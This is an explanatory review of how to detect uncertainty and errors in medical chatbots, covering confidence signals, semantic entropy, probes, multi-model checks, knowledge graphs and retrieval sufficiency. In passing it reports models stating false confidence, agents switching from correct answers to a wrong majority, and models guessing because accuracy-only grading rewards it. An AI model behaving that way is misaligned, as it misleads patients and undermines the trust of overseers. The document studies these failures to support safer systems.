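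The ratings were still useful for ranking the answers. The 53% of answers in which GPT-6 Sol was most confident were 94.2% accurate, compared with 82.7% for all its answers. But when it stated a confidence between 80% and 90%, it was right only 41% of the time, so a developer could use the ratings only after checking how accurate the answers are at each confidence level on questions with known answers. The researchers ran each test once, so it is unclear how stable the ratings are.

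The same overconfidence appears outside medicine. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence was about 98%, but its accuracy was about 82%. Anthropic's Fable 5 was better calibrated.

A model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions may be poorly calibrated on flawed ones. On 500 MedMCQA questions, Tahermazandarani and colleagues found that GPT-5 stated 81% confidence on average and was right 83% of the time. When they removed the correct option, it chose a wrong one 81% of the time, and its average confidence fell only to 69%. GPT-4o's confidence fell even less, from 91% to 86%.

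### Agreement among repeated answers

Because the software picks words partly at random, the same question can produce different answers. A developer can ask it K times and use the share of answers that match the most common one:

confidence = (number of matching answers) / K

If seven of ten answers to a question agree, the confidence is 70%. This method needs only the text of the answers, but generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one.

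*Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, the 2023 paper that introduced Google's Med-PaLM, included an early medical test, the Flan-PaLM experiment described earlier. Flan-PaLM generated 41 answers to each MedQA question. When answers to 45% of the questions were withheld, its accuracy on the rest was 82.5%.

Flan-PaLM answered 67.6% of all the questions correctly in a run with 11 answers per question. If its accuracy with 41 answers was similar, the system withheld about 23 wrong answers and 22 right ones for every 100 questions. That means it withheld about 70% of the wrong answers, but nearly half of its abstentions were unnecessary.

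The researchers called the analysis preliminary. Others have since extended the method to free text and looked for questions on which models consistently give wrong answers.

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces 100 questions in which a familiar pattern leads to the wrong answer. One describes a patient on blood thinners, which normally raises concern about bleeding in the brain, but the patient was born without a brain. The researchers ran each model 15 times per question, changing the patient's age by up to ten days to vary the input without changing the clinical problem.

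The best model, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 52% accuracy, compared with 66% for five physicians. Agreement among the runs overstated the accuracy of even the top models. DeepSeek-R1 was consistently wrong on eight of the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed, with at most four of its 15 answers right on each. Its wrong answers to a question could differ from one another, so this does not show complete agreement on all eight. The questions were designed to mislead, so errors of this kind are probably less common in ordinary use.

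Agreement among a model's repeated answers measures how stable the answer is, so it cannot reveal a knowledge gap that produces the same error every time. Some newer signals also reflect how the agreement came about, which matters most for such errors.

### Semantic entropy

Counting matching answers is easy when each answer is a letter, but free-text answers can express the same meaning in different words, such as "Start at 40" and "Screening begins at age forty." *Semantic entropy* measures how much the answers differ in meaning. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes three steps: collecting several answers, grouping those with the same meaning, and calculating the entropy of the groups. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, and a second language model or a smaller classifier checks this.

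If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the formula in *HalluScan* (2026) is:

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

Suppose a chatbot is asked ten times at what age a woman at average risk should start having mammograms. It answers 40 seven times, 50 twice and 45 once.

| Meaning | Answers | Share (p) | −p ln p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start at 40 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Start at 50 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Start at 45 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
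| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

The entropy is about 0.80 nats, the unit used when entropy is calculated with natural logarithms. The maximum for ten answers is ln 10, or about 2.30, which occurs when every answer has a different meaning. Entropy also depends on how the minority answers are spread. If the three minority answers all had different meanings, it would rise to 0.94, although seven of the ten answers would still have the same meaning.

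If all ten answers mean 40, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0 because ln 1 = 0. The entropy is also 0 if all ten give the outdated age of 50. Semantic entropy therefore cannot distinguish a fact the model knows well from an error it always repeats.

Converting entropy to a confidence score also requires choosing a formula. For questions with four options, *Calibrated?* (2026) uses 1 − H / ln 4. If ten answers split 7, 2 and 1, this formula gives a confidence of 0.42, while simple agreement, the share of answers matching the most common one, gives 0.70. Neither score can be treated as the probability of being right until it has been checked against known answers.

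Grouping the answers takes additional computation. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and checking each pair in both directions can take 90 comparisons. Grouping can also introduce errors. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) uses GPT-4.1 to compare the answers and puts any that are linked by a chain of matches into one group. With this method, one mistaken match can merge two groups and make the model look more certain than it is.

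Small samples can also hide disagreement. If a model gives a different answer 5% of the time, ten samples will miss it about 60% of the time. *SENECA* (2026) estimates entropy from small samples. Its comparison distinguishes the version of semantic entropy described above, which needs only the text, from one that also uses token probabilities.

### Differences between specialties and question types

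*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) gives the most detailed medical comparison. It tested ten open models on 1,810 multiple-choice questions from 11 specialties. The models wrote out their answers and marked an option letter, and the researchers grouped the answers by letter, which was easier than grouping answers to patients' questions would be.

Semantic entropy performed best overall, ahead of token probabilities and stated confidence. The overall pattern changed little in a run with more randomness, where semantic entropy's AUROC ranged from 0.67 for Mistral-7B to 0.90 for DeepSeek-R1-70B.

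The averages concealed large differences between specialties. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4.1, which the researchers tested separately.

| Specialty | Accuracy | AUROC of semantic entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical psychology | 94% | 0.95 |
| Cardiology | 89% | 0.90 |
| Gastroenterology | 90% | 0.75 |
| Clinical laboratory science | 93% | 0.71 |
| Speech-language pathology | 31% | 0.50 |

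Accuracy did not predict how well the signal worked. GPT-4.1 was about equally accurate in cardiology and gastroenterology, but its errors were much easier to detect in cardiology. Some of these differences may be due to chance. The AUROC for clinical psychology, for example, is based on 106 questions with only six or seven errors.

The speech-language pathology result needs particular caution because every model scored between 27% and 35%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The questions or the answer key may be flawed. Testoni and Calixto also report nearly perfect calibration for GPT-4.1 in that specialty, which is hard to reconcile with its 31% accuracy and AUROC of 0.50.

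The signal also generally separated right from wrong answers less well on harder types of question, and questions about procedures and operations were the hardest. Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, a model trained further on medical text, was the most accurate on procedure questions, yet its confidence was the least reliable there.

Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, had the best discrimination across all question types despite the lowest accuracy. A weak model may make many errors by guessing, and its guesses vary between samples, whereas a larger share of a stronger model's remaining errors could be mistakes it repeats. Bentegeac and colleagues found the opposite trend with token probabilities, which discriminated better in more accurate models. The two studies used different signals and mostly different models, so neither trend can be relied on as a general rule.

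Testoni and Calixto also tested a signal that takes less computation, for models that show their reasoning. They counted the words or word fragments, self-directed questions, and occurrences of "Wait" in the reasoning, then trained a simple formula on 40% of the questions to predict correctness from these counts. On the remaining questions in the common specialties, the formula's AUROC was 0.79 for DeepSeek-R1-70B and 0.77 for s1.1-32B. Semantic entropy reached 0.84 and 0.86, but it needed ten answers instead of one. The formula worked less well for s1.1-32B in the less common specialties, and it cannot be used when a company hides the reasoning.

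### Token probabilities

For a multiple-choice question, the confidence signal can be the probability of the chosen letter, which is a single *token* (a word or word fragment). Tahermazandarani and colleagues calculate it from the model's raw scores for the K options, called logits (ℓ):

p_k = exp(ℓ_k) / Σ exp(ℓ_j), with the sum over all K options

Reading the probability a model assigns to its answer letter takes almost no extra computation because the model calculates it anyway. In Bentegeac and colleagues' study, this probability was much better than the model's stated confidence at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers, and it did better in all nine models. Its AUROC ranged from 0.71 for Phi-3-Mini to 0.87 for GPT-4o.

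GPT-4o was right 98% of the time when the probability was above the best threshold and 66% of the time when it was below. The threshold rounds to 100%, so the raw probabilities were far from calibrated. If GPT-4o abstained below the threshold, it would decline about 28 of every 100 questions, including about 19 it would have answered correctly. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold on the same questions they used to test it.

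The signal was weaker for small models in another language. On questions from mainland China, the AUROC was 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8b.

Longer answers are harder to score. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens penalizes length. If every token has a probability of 95%, a five-token answer scores 77% and a 20-token answer scores 36%. Averaging avoids this, but one doubtful dose can barely affect the average when most of the other words are predictable. Both methods also mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. For DeepSeek-R1-70B and s1.1-32B, which wrote out their answers, Testoni and Calixto measured AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.77 with these methods, well below those for semantic entropy.

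Reasoning can also make the probability of an answer a poor measure of uncertainty. After writing several paragraphs that favor option B, a model will give the letter B a high probability even if the reasoning is wrong. Bentegeac and colleagues did not test reasoning models but expected them to be harder to assess.

Many developers cannot get these probabilities. Claude and Gemini did not provide them when Bentegeac and colleagues ran their study, and Tahermazandarani and colleagues could not get them for GPT-5. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho requested them from GPT-6 Sol with reasoning turned off and received incomplete data.

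Those two researchers also tested Jev, a model released by TypeSafe AI in September 2026 that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The company trained it to make these probabilities match how often it is right. Its AUROC was 0.85 on MetaMedQA but only 0.65 on DiagnosisArena, a set of difficult published cases. Despite Jev's calibration training, about a quarter of the DiagnosisArena answers to which it gave a probability of at least 90% were wrong.

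Token probabilities can sometimes reveal uncertainty that a model's stated confidence does not. When Tahermazandarani and colleagues deleted the correct option, Llama-3-8B's stated confidence averaged 97%, but its average token probability was 28%, close to an even split among four options. GPT-4o's token probability was still 88%, slightly higher than its stated confidence of 86%. Token probability therefore has to be tested as a measure of uncertainty separately for each model.

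### The model's estimate that its answer is true

Another method is to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true or false. The signal, called *P(True)*, is the probability that the model gives to the word "True". Kadavath and colleagues proposed it in 2022. One common version is:

P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2, P(True) is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The method requires one extra short request and access to token probabilities. It reduces a long answer to a single yes-or-no judgment, which avoids scoring every word.

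None of the medical studies discussed here tested P(True) itself. The closest, *Rethinking LLM Verification* (Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026), had models judge each answer option separately as true, false or unknown and state how confident they were. GPT-5.5's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69 on questions from the medical set MedReason. P(True) might do better or worse, since it uses token probabilities instead of a stated number.

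The main weakness of having a model check its own answer is that the model relies on the same knowledge it used to write the answer. If it has learned that mammograms should start at 50, it will probably judge that answer to be true.

### Classifiers trained on internal activations

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called *activations* or hidden states, for every token. Researchers can train a small classifier, or *probe*, to predict from these numbers whether an answer is wrong. They collect many of the model's answers, label each one right or wrong, record the activations, and train the probe to predict the labels from them.

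*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) gives the formula for a simple probe:

probability of error = σ(w · u), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here u is the list of activations from one layer at one position in the text, and w is a list of weights the probe learns. The probe multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results to get a single score. A score of 0 means a 50% chance of error, and a score of 2 means an 88% chance.

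A trained probe takes almost no compute to run. It can use the model's activations from before or after the model writes its answer. *No Answer Needed* (2025) uses activations from before the answer to predict, from the question alone, whether the model will answer correctly. A system could then abstain without generating an answer. *Semantic Entropy Probes* trains its probes to predict semantic entropy from a single answer, which avoids collecting ten.

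*Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) trained probes on the activations from correct and incorrect medical answers and used the layer that detected errors best. Choosing the best of many layers can make a probe look more accurate than it is, unless the final test uses new questions.

Probes often fail on new kinds of questions. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that simple probes and elaborate detectors performed close to chance outside the data they were trained on, even on similar tasks. The probes had apparently learned features of particular datasets instead of a general sign of error. A probe trained on exam questions could fail on messages from patients, so a developer would need labeled examples from the setting where the system will be used.

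### Whether "I don't know" reflects real doubt

A model's decision to abstain is also a signal, but findings from two studies seem to conflict on how useful it is. The 2025 study *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge* found no significant correlation between how often models answered and how accurate they were. In August 2026, Ranjan and colleagues reported that "unknown" verdicts were associated with lower confidence and concluded that they reflect genuine uncertainty.

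The 2025 result is weaker than it sounds. The researchers gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus more than 24,000 questions with an "I do not know" option, but they calculated the correlation across disease categories rather than individual questions. The correlation was 0.12 for Claude and 0.43 for GPT-4. The p-values imply that there were only about 14 categories, too few for even a correlation of 0.43 to be statistically significant.

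In the study's published counts, GPT-4 was right on 59.5% of the numerical questions that both models answered and 51.5% of the 7,348 that it answered and Claude declined. So Claude tended to decline questions that were harder for GPT-4 too, although the difference was modest.

The 2026 result has a different weakness. Ranjan and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with the same models' stated confidence, and a model can be consistent without being right. They also show the pattern only in charts.

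Using only its own knowledge, GPT-5.5 declined to judge 2.1% of the MedReason options. A rough comparison of its accuracy in this run and in one that required a verdict suggests that it would have judged only about half of those options correctly, versus 89% of all options. These abstentions therefore seem to reflect real doubt.

The result changed when the researchers supplied a reasoning trace and told the models to use no other knowledge. GPT-5.5 then declined to judge 3.2% of the options, but the same calculation suggests it would have judged more than 80% of those correctly. In that test, an answer of "unknown" could mean only that the trace did not cover the option.

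The two studies are compatible if models are usually right when they say "I don't know" but say it too rarely. Jev's results on MetaMedQA fit this explanation. It chose "I don't know or cannot answer" 18 times, 17 of them correctly, but that was the correct response to 162 questions. GPT-6 Sol chose it on only 8.6% of those questions. Neither model's prompt mentioned that some questions might be unanswerable. An "I don't know" is therefore worth acting on, but a definite answer is not evidence that the model knows the answer.

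### Comparing the signals

Most of these studies did not separate errors by the kind of gap that caused them. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) did look at sources of uncertainty, testing 16 methods on three open models. Adding questions labeled "IA", apparently for ambiguous input, lowered every method's AUROC on all three models. For semantic entropy on Gemma-3-12b, it fell from 0.80 to 0.73. This suggests the signals will be less reliable when a patient leaves out an important detail.

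The AUROCs in the table come from different models and questions, so small differences between rows mean little. The last column is mostly inferred from how each signal works.

| Signal | Access needed | Cost | Measured discrimination (AUROC) | Gaps it can catch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | Text | About one answer | 0.51–0.70 in 2024 tests; 0.73–0.80 for GPT-6 Sol | Some weakly learned facts; a missing detail if the model notices it |
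| Agreement among samples | Text | 10 to 41 answers in these studies | No AUROC reported; accuracy rose from about 68% to 82.5% at 55% coverage | Weakly learned facts; misses errors the model repeats |
| Semantic entropy | Text; some versions need token probabilities | About 10 answers, plus grouping | 0.67–0.90 for ten open models; 0.50–0.95 for GPT-4.1, by specialty | Weakly learned facts and some conflicts between old and new advice; weaker on ambiguous questions |
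| Features of the reasoning | Visible reasoning text | One answer, plus training on labeled answers | 0.77–0.79 in common specialties | Questions the model finds difficult; misses errors it reaches easily |
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities | One answer | 0.71–0.87 for a single letter; 0.66–0.77 for written-out answers | Weakly learned facts; misses outdated facts the model has learned well |
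| P(True) | Token probabilities | One extra short request | Not tested in these medical studies | Errors the model can recognize on a second look |
| Probes on activations | Internal activations | Very low after training on labeled answers | Close to 0.5 outside the training data in one non-medical study | Kinds of error that resemble its training examples |

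## Checking the model against other models and outside sources

A model's own confidence signals can miss errors that the model repeats, so developers also check its answers against other language models, structured collections of medical facts, and documents retrieved for each question.

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot, "Can I take clarithromycin with my statin?" and it replies, "Yes, that's fine." Clarithromycin is an antibiotic, and statins lower cholesterol. Whether they are safe together depends on the statin. Clarithromycin slows the breakdown of simvastatin, which can then build up and damage muscle, so patients should not take the two together. It has much less effect on rosuvastatin. The chatbot may lack information about simvastatin's interaction with clarithromycin, or its answer may be based on a statin that the patient never named.

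### Reviewing or challenging an answer

Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, proposed two ways for other models to expose a gap like this. In the method they call Cooperate, models review the answer together:

1. The chatbot answers the question.
2. Several reviewers comment on the answer. They can be different models, or the same model after it has written a passage about a particular field, such as pharmacology.
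3. A judge model reads the comments and accepts or rejects the answer. If it rejects the answer, the system abstains.

In Compete, other models try to change the chatbot's mind:

1. The chatbot answers the question.
2. Another model writes a different answer and a passage supporting it.
3. The chatbot reads the passage and answers the question again.
4. The system repeats this with several alternative answers and abstains if the chatbot changes its answer in most cases.

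With Cooperate, a reviewer that has just written about pharmacology might point out the problem with simvastatin. With Compete, another model would write a passage about muscle damage to support "No", and the chatbot would have to keep its "Yes" after reading it. The opposing passage does not have to be true, so a change of answer shows only that the chatbot's first answer was easy to change.

Feng and colleagues tested both methods with Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-70B and ChatGPT, all long superseded. The four datasets covered general knowledge (MMLU), multi-step reasoning about facts, common sense, and propaganda techniques in news articles. They compared the methods with 11 others, including thresholds on token probabilities, stated confidence, and agreement among repeated answers. In nine of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, either Cooperate or Compete had the highest accuracy on the questions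 it answered. The methods also increased the share of correct decisions about when to abstain by up to 19.3% over the strongest alternative.

Compete's high accuracy came partly from answering fewer questions. With ChatGPT on MMLU, it was right on 94.7% of the questions it answered, but the published scores imply that it answered only about 34 of every 100. About two of those answers were wrong, and it declined about 38 questions that ChatGPT would have answered correctly. A method that set a threshold on agreement among repeated answers answered about 80 of every 100 questions, got 19 wrong, and declined only seven that ChatGPT would have answered correctly. Compete may still be the better choice where errors are dangerous, but a fair comparison would raise the agreement threshold until both methods answered the same number of questions.

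Compete also had the highest average abstention rate on a set of ambiguous questions and on questions about elections held in 2023. The researchers expected models trained on earlier text to decline the election questions. Compete may also help models decline questions about medical advice that has changed since training, although the researchers did not test this.

### Voting before and after discussion

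If several models answer the same question, the system can use their agreement as a confidence signal. Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, tested whether agreement is still a useful signal after a discussion. They assigned three specialist roles to one model and had each role analyze a medical exam question separately and vote. The model then summarized the three analyses, and each role read the summary and voted again.

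The researchers tested this with three open models on MedQA and on VM14K, a set of Vietnamese medical questions. Discussion made unanimous votes more common but hardly changed accuracy. The AUROC of agreement fell from 0.62–0.69 to 0.54–0.57, which is close to chance.

The cause was conformity. When the votes split two to one and the dissenter was right, it switched to the majority's wrong answer 59% to 72% of the time. Wrong dissenters switched only slightly more often. In a simulation where only the wrong dissenters switched, agreement kept nearly all of its value as a signal.

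Using three different models did not prevent the loss. The table shows results on 2,000 Vietnamese questions, before and after discussion.

| | Three copies of Qwen3-32B | Three different models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions with a unanimous vote | 72.3% → 94.9% | 39.6% → 78.9% |
| Accuracy of unanimous answers | 79.8% → 72.7% | 86.3% → 73.5% |
| AUROC of agreement | 0.65 → 0.54 | 0.68 → 0.57 |

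Different models agreed unanimously less often before discussion than after it, but their unanimous answers were more reliable. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend basing referrals on the votes cast before discussion. If two models approve the statin and a third warns about simvastatin, the system should refer the question before discussion can change the third model's vote. The same reasoning suggests that the reviewers in Cooperate should answer the question themselves before seeing the chatbot's answer.

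Even the early votes were a weaker signal than agreement among five answers from a single model (AUROC 0.66 to 0.78). The single model generated those answers at a higher randomness setting, which may explain part of the difference. All the models were small or medium-sized, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and none used a reasoning mode.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

A second model is useful only if it is right when the first is wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with answers from two public leaderboards. On Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared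 with 12.7% by chance.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Replacing a weak second model with a better one may therefore add less independent evidence than the better model's accuracy suggests.

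Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, because exam writers design some wrong options to be tempting and some answer keys contain errors. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, used a stricter baseline that accounts for how often each model picks each letter. On 46 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 and gave the same wrong answer on ten of them (71%, against an expected 38%). With Claude Opus 4.7, it was six of 12, which could be due to chance. The models also tended to repeat these shared errors when asked again, so neither a second model nor repeated sampling would have reliably flagged them.

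The formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gives the share of false claims that two models both accept:

shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims about drug interactions. If their errors were independent (ρ = 0), both would accept the same 4% of these claims. If ρ were 0.36, both would accept the same 9.8%.

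That correlation is the average Gorbett and colleagues measured for pairs from the same model family, using probes on the models' activations. For pairs from different families it was 0.26, which would lower the 9.8% only to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate would lower the 9.8% to 4.2%, even with the higher correlation. Gorbett and colleagues also found little benefit from pairing models from different families. Shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

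*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) selected groups of five models for their diversity. Under majority vote, the diverse groups gave 14.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 15.4 for ordinary groups that answered the same number of questions. When four of the five models had to agree, diversity made no clear difference.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote did not show which one.

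Sometimes no model has the right answer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and pointed out that if all of them fail on a share β of the questions, no method of choosing among their answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. On multiple-choice questions β was close to zero, but it was higher when models had to write their own answers to some of the same questions. Patients' questions are open-ended, so multiple-choice tests may overstate how much a second model helps.

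Developers can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give two models a claim and its opposite, such as "Clarithromycin is safe with simvastatin" and "Clarithromycin is not safe with simvastatin". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. In their tests of models' text outputs, this method caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors. It misses errors where both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. Developers need outside evidence to catch those errors. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) tests unanimous answers by retrieving evidence against them.

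### Searching a graph of medical facts

A *knowledge graph* stores facts as links between entities, such as "clarithromycin – slows the breakdown of – simvastatin". A program can follow these links from what the patient has said to related facts that might change the answer.

Dang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *KnowGuard*, built a graph from more than 300 World Health Organization guidelines. It has about 22,000 entities and over 100,000 links. Their system, also called KnowGuard, uses it during a conversation with a patient:

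1. It searches the graph for facts related to the patient's latest reply.
2. It adds facts linked to entities it has already found.
3. It ranks all these facts and keeps the best ones, giving older evidence less weight as the conversation continues.
4. A language model reads the patient's information and the top-ranked facts, then either gives a diagnosis or asks another question.

The ranking formula is:

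priority = (0.2 × similarity + 0.6 × relevance + 0.35 × coherence) × population weight

Similarity measures how close the fact is in meaning to the patient's reply. A language model rates the fact's relevance. Coherence measures how often the fact's two entities have already come up. The population weight is 1.15 for facts about the patient's group, such as adolescents, and 1 for other facts.

For the statin question, the search would start at clarithromycin and could reach simvastatin. If it finds that link, the language model has a reason to ask which statin the patient takes. If the graph has no such link, the system cannot distinguish a safe combination from one the guidelines never covered. Even when the link is there, a language model still decides whether the evidence is sufficient.

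The researchers tested KnowGuard with GPT-4 on 3,061 cases from MedQA, AfriMed-QA and CRAFT-MD. Each conversation began with only the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and a simulated patient revealed other details when asked. The table shows results for versions that wrote out their reasoning and combined repeated answers.

| System | AfriMed-QA | MedQA | CRAFT-MD | Average turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
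| KnowGuard | 73.2% | 74.1% | 72.0% | 5.3–6.5 |
| Model decides yes or no whether to abstain | 64.6% | 72.9% | 70.0% | 12.2–13.8 |
| Model rates its confidence on a described scale | 61.4% | 65.5% | 66.3% | 5.3–6.3 |

The paper's headline result, a gain of 3.93 percentage points in accuracy with 7.27 fewer turns, comes from comparing KnowGuard with the yes-or-no method. KnowGuard was also nearly 9 points more accurate on average than the confidence scale, and this comparison is more informative because the conversations were about equally long.

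These results are promising, but they mostly measure how well the system collects details that a truthful patient can supply. Every case had an answer, so the test does not show whether KnowGuard declines to answer when medicine has no answer or when the graph lacks the necessary fact. The weights in the ranking formula also performed best in most comparisons on these same three datasets, which may slightly inflate the measured accuracy. Dang and colleagues describe KnowGuard as a research prototype and do not intend it for clinical use.

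In one of their examples, a patient has abdominal pain, and the search finds a link between a class of HIV drugs and acute pancreatitis. A graph could also find this kind of connection for clarithromycin and simvastatin.

### Judging whether retrieved text is enough

Most systems that look things up retrieve ordinary documents, which can be on the right topic without answering the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the retrieved text *sufficient* if it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

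A page stating that "some antibiotics interact with statins" is relevant to the patient's question but insufficient. A leaflet that warns only about simvastatin is also insufficient, because the patient may take another statin. A table covering every statin would be sufficient under this definition, even though the patient hasn't said which one they take, because the system could give the answer for each.

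To automate the judgment, the researchers gave a language model the question and the text and asked whether the text was enough to answer the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult general-knowledge cases. The check does not require the correct answer, so a developer can run it on live questions.

However, the definition does not require the text to be true, so a superseded leaflet that approves the combination would pass.

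Without such a check, retrieval can make a model less cautious. When Joren and colleagues added retrieved text, Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's only slightly, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Part of this drop is desirable, because the text lets models answer questions they otherwise couldn't. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the text was insufficient. The researchers suggest that adding any text may make a model more confident.

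In a medical comparison from KnowGuard, GPT-4 with long retrieved documents stopped asking questions after two to three turns and was right about 58% of the time. When it rated its own confidence without documents, it continued for about five turns and was right about 64% of the time.

Abstaining whenever the text is insufficient would be too strict for many uses. The models in Joren and colleagues' study still answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient text correctly, mostly because they had learned the answers in training. Some of these correct answers may have been lucky guesses, which are easy to make on yes-or-no questions like the one about the statin. A medical developer might still reasonably withhold answers when the text is insufficient.

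Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in a simple statistical formula that predicts the risk of error, and the system abstains when that risk is too high. This raised accuracy on answered questions by up to 10% compared with using confidence alone, but it gave no benefit for one model on a difficult dataset. Models sometimes failed to answer correctly even when the text was sufficient, and in those cases they usually gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

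Feng and colleagues built a system that first decides whether to abstain without any documents. If it abstains, it retrieves text and decides again, and a second abstention suggests that the search found nothing useful. This reduced the rate of wrong answers by 21% to 57%. But the system does not search when the model is confidently wrong at the first step, so a confident "yes" about the statin would reach the patient unchecked.

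### Flagging questions outside the library

A system can also check whether a question falls within its subject before it retrieves or writes anything. *Energy Landscapes Enable Reliable Abstention in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Shankar, Wong and colleagues, 2025) develops such a check for an assistant that uses women's health guidelines. Questions about finance are easy to reject, but it is dangerous when a question only seems to fall within the subject, such as one about diabetes from someone who isn't pregnant, when the guidelines cover only diabetes in pregnancy.

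Their method converts each question into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. A small neural network turns this list into a single score, called *energy*. The researchers trained the network to give low energy to questions that the guidelines cover and high energy to others. In simplified form, the main penalty for each pair of questions during training is:

penalty = ln(1 + exp(E_in − E_out + m))

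E_in is the energy of a covered question, E_out is the energy of an uncovered one, and m is the desired gap between them. The penalty is small when the uncovered question has much higher energy. In use, the system abstains if a question's energy is above a threshold. The score takes little computation because the system doesn't have to generate any answers.

The covered questions came from 2.6 million that ChatGPT generated from guidelines. The researchers created difficult uncovered questions by replacing women's health terms with similar terms from other specialties, such as "uterus" with "prostate". Easier uncovered questions came from general medical and reading-comprehension datasets.

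On the difficult questions, energy scoring had an AUROC of 0.961, compared with 0.950 for a standard classifier. With the threshold set to accept about 95% of covered questions, energy scoring still wrongly accepted 23.5% of the difficult uncovered ones, a useful improvement on the classifier's 33.1%. On the easy questions, a simple search for similar covered questions did at least as well as either method.

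Real patients' questions may be harder. The researchers used the same word-swapping procedure to make the training questions and the difficult test questions, so the network may have partly learned to recognize the swaps. They also did not connect the score to a complete assistant or test it with clinicians.

This assistant would probably give the statin question a high energy score and could then abstain. If the patient added that she was pregnant, the question could fall within the assistant's subject and get a low score, even if no document in the library mentioned the interaction. The score measures whether a question resembles the covered ones, so the system still needs to check whether the text it retrieves is enough to answer the question.

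### Which gaps each check can find

None of these studies sorted its results by kind of gap, so the table is mostly inferred from how each check works.

| Gap | Other models | Knowledge graph | Retrieved documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model never learned that clarithromycin affects simvastatin | Found if another model has learned it | Found if the graph contains the link | Found if the library covers it and the search succeeds |
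| Advice about the combination has changed | Missed if all the models learned the old advice | Found if the graph uses the new guideline | Found if the library is current; an old document can pass as sufficient |
| The patient did not name the statin | Missed if the models make the same assumption | Found if the graph shows that the answer depends on the statin | Found if the text covers only some statins; a full table allows an answer for each |
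| Experts disagree about a less-studied combination | Found if the models disagree too | Found only if the guidelines record the uncertainty | Found if the text is inconclusive or contradictory |

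## Training a model to say it does not know

Thresholds and outside checks leave the model unchanged. Developers can also train the model to abstain, but other parts of its development reward guessing.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the problem to how tests are graded. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is never worse. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

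Developers use such scores to choose between training methods and models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the 2026 *Nature* version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy, but it answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

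Some errors arise earlier, in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplified conditions, that a pretrained model's error rate on arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in the text. Their example is birthdays, which follow no pattern a model could learn. The dose of a rarely used drug may be similar. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead of making these errors, but grading by accuracy discourages that.

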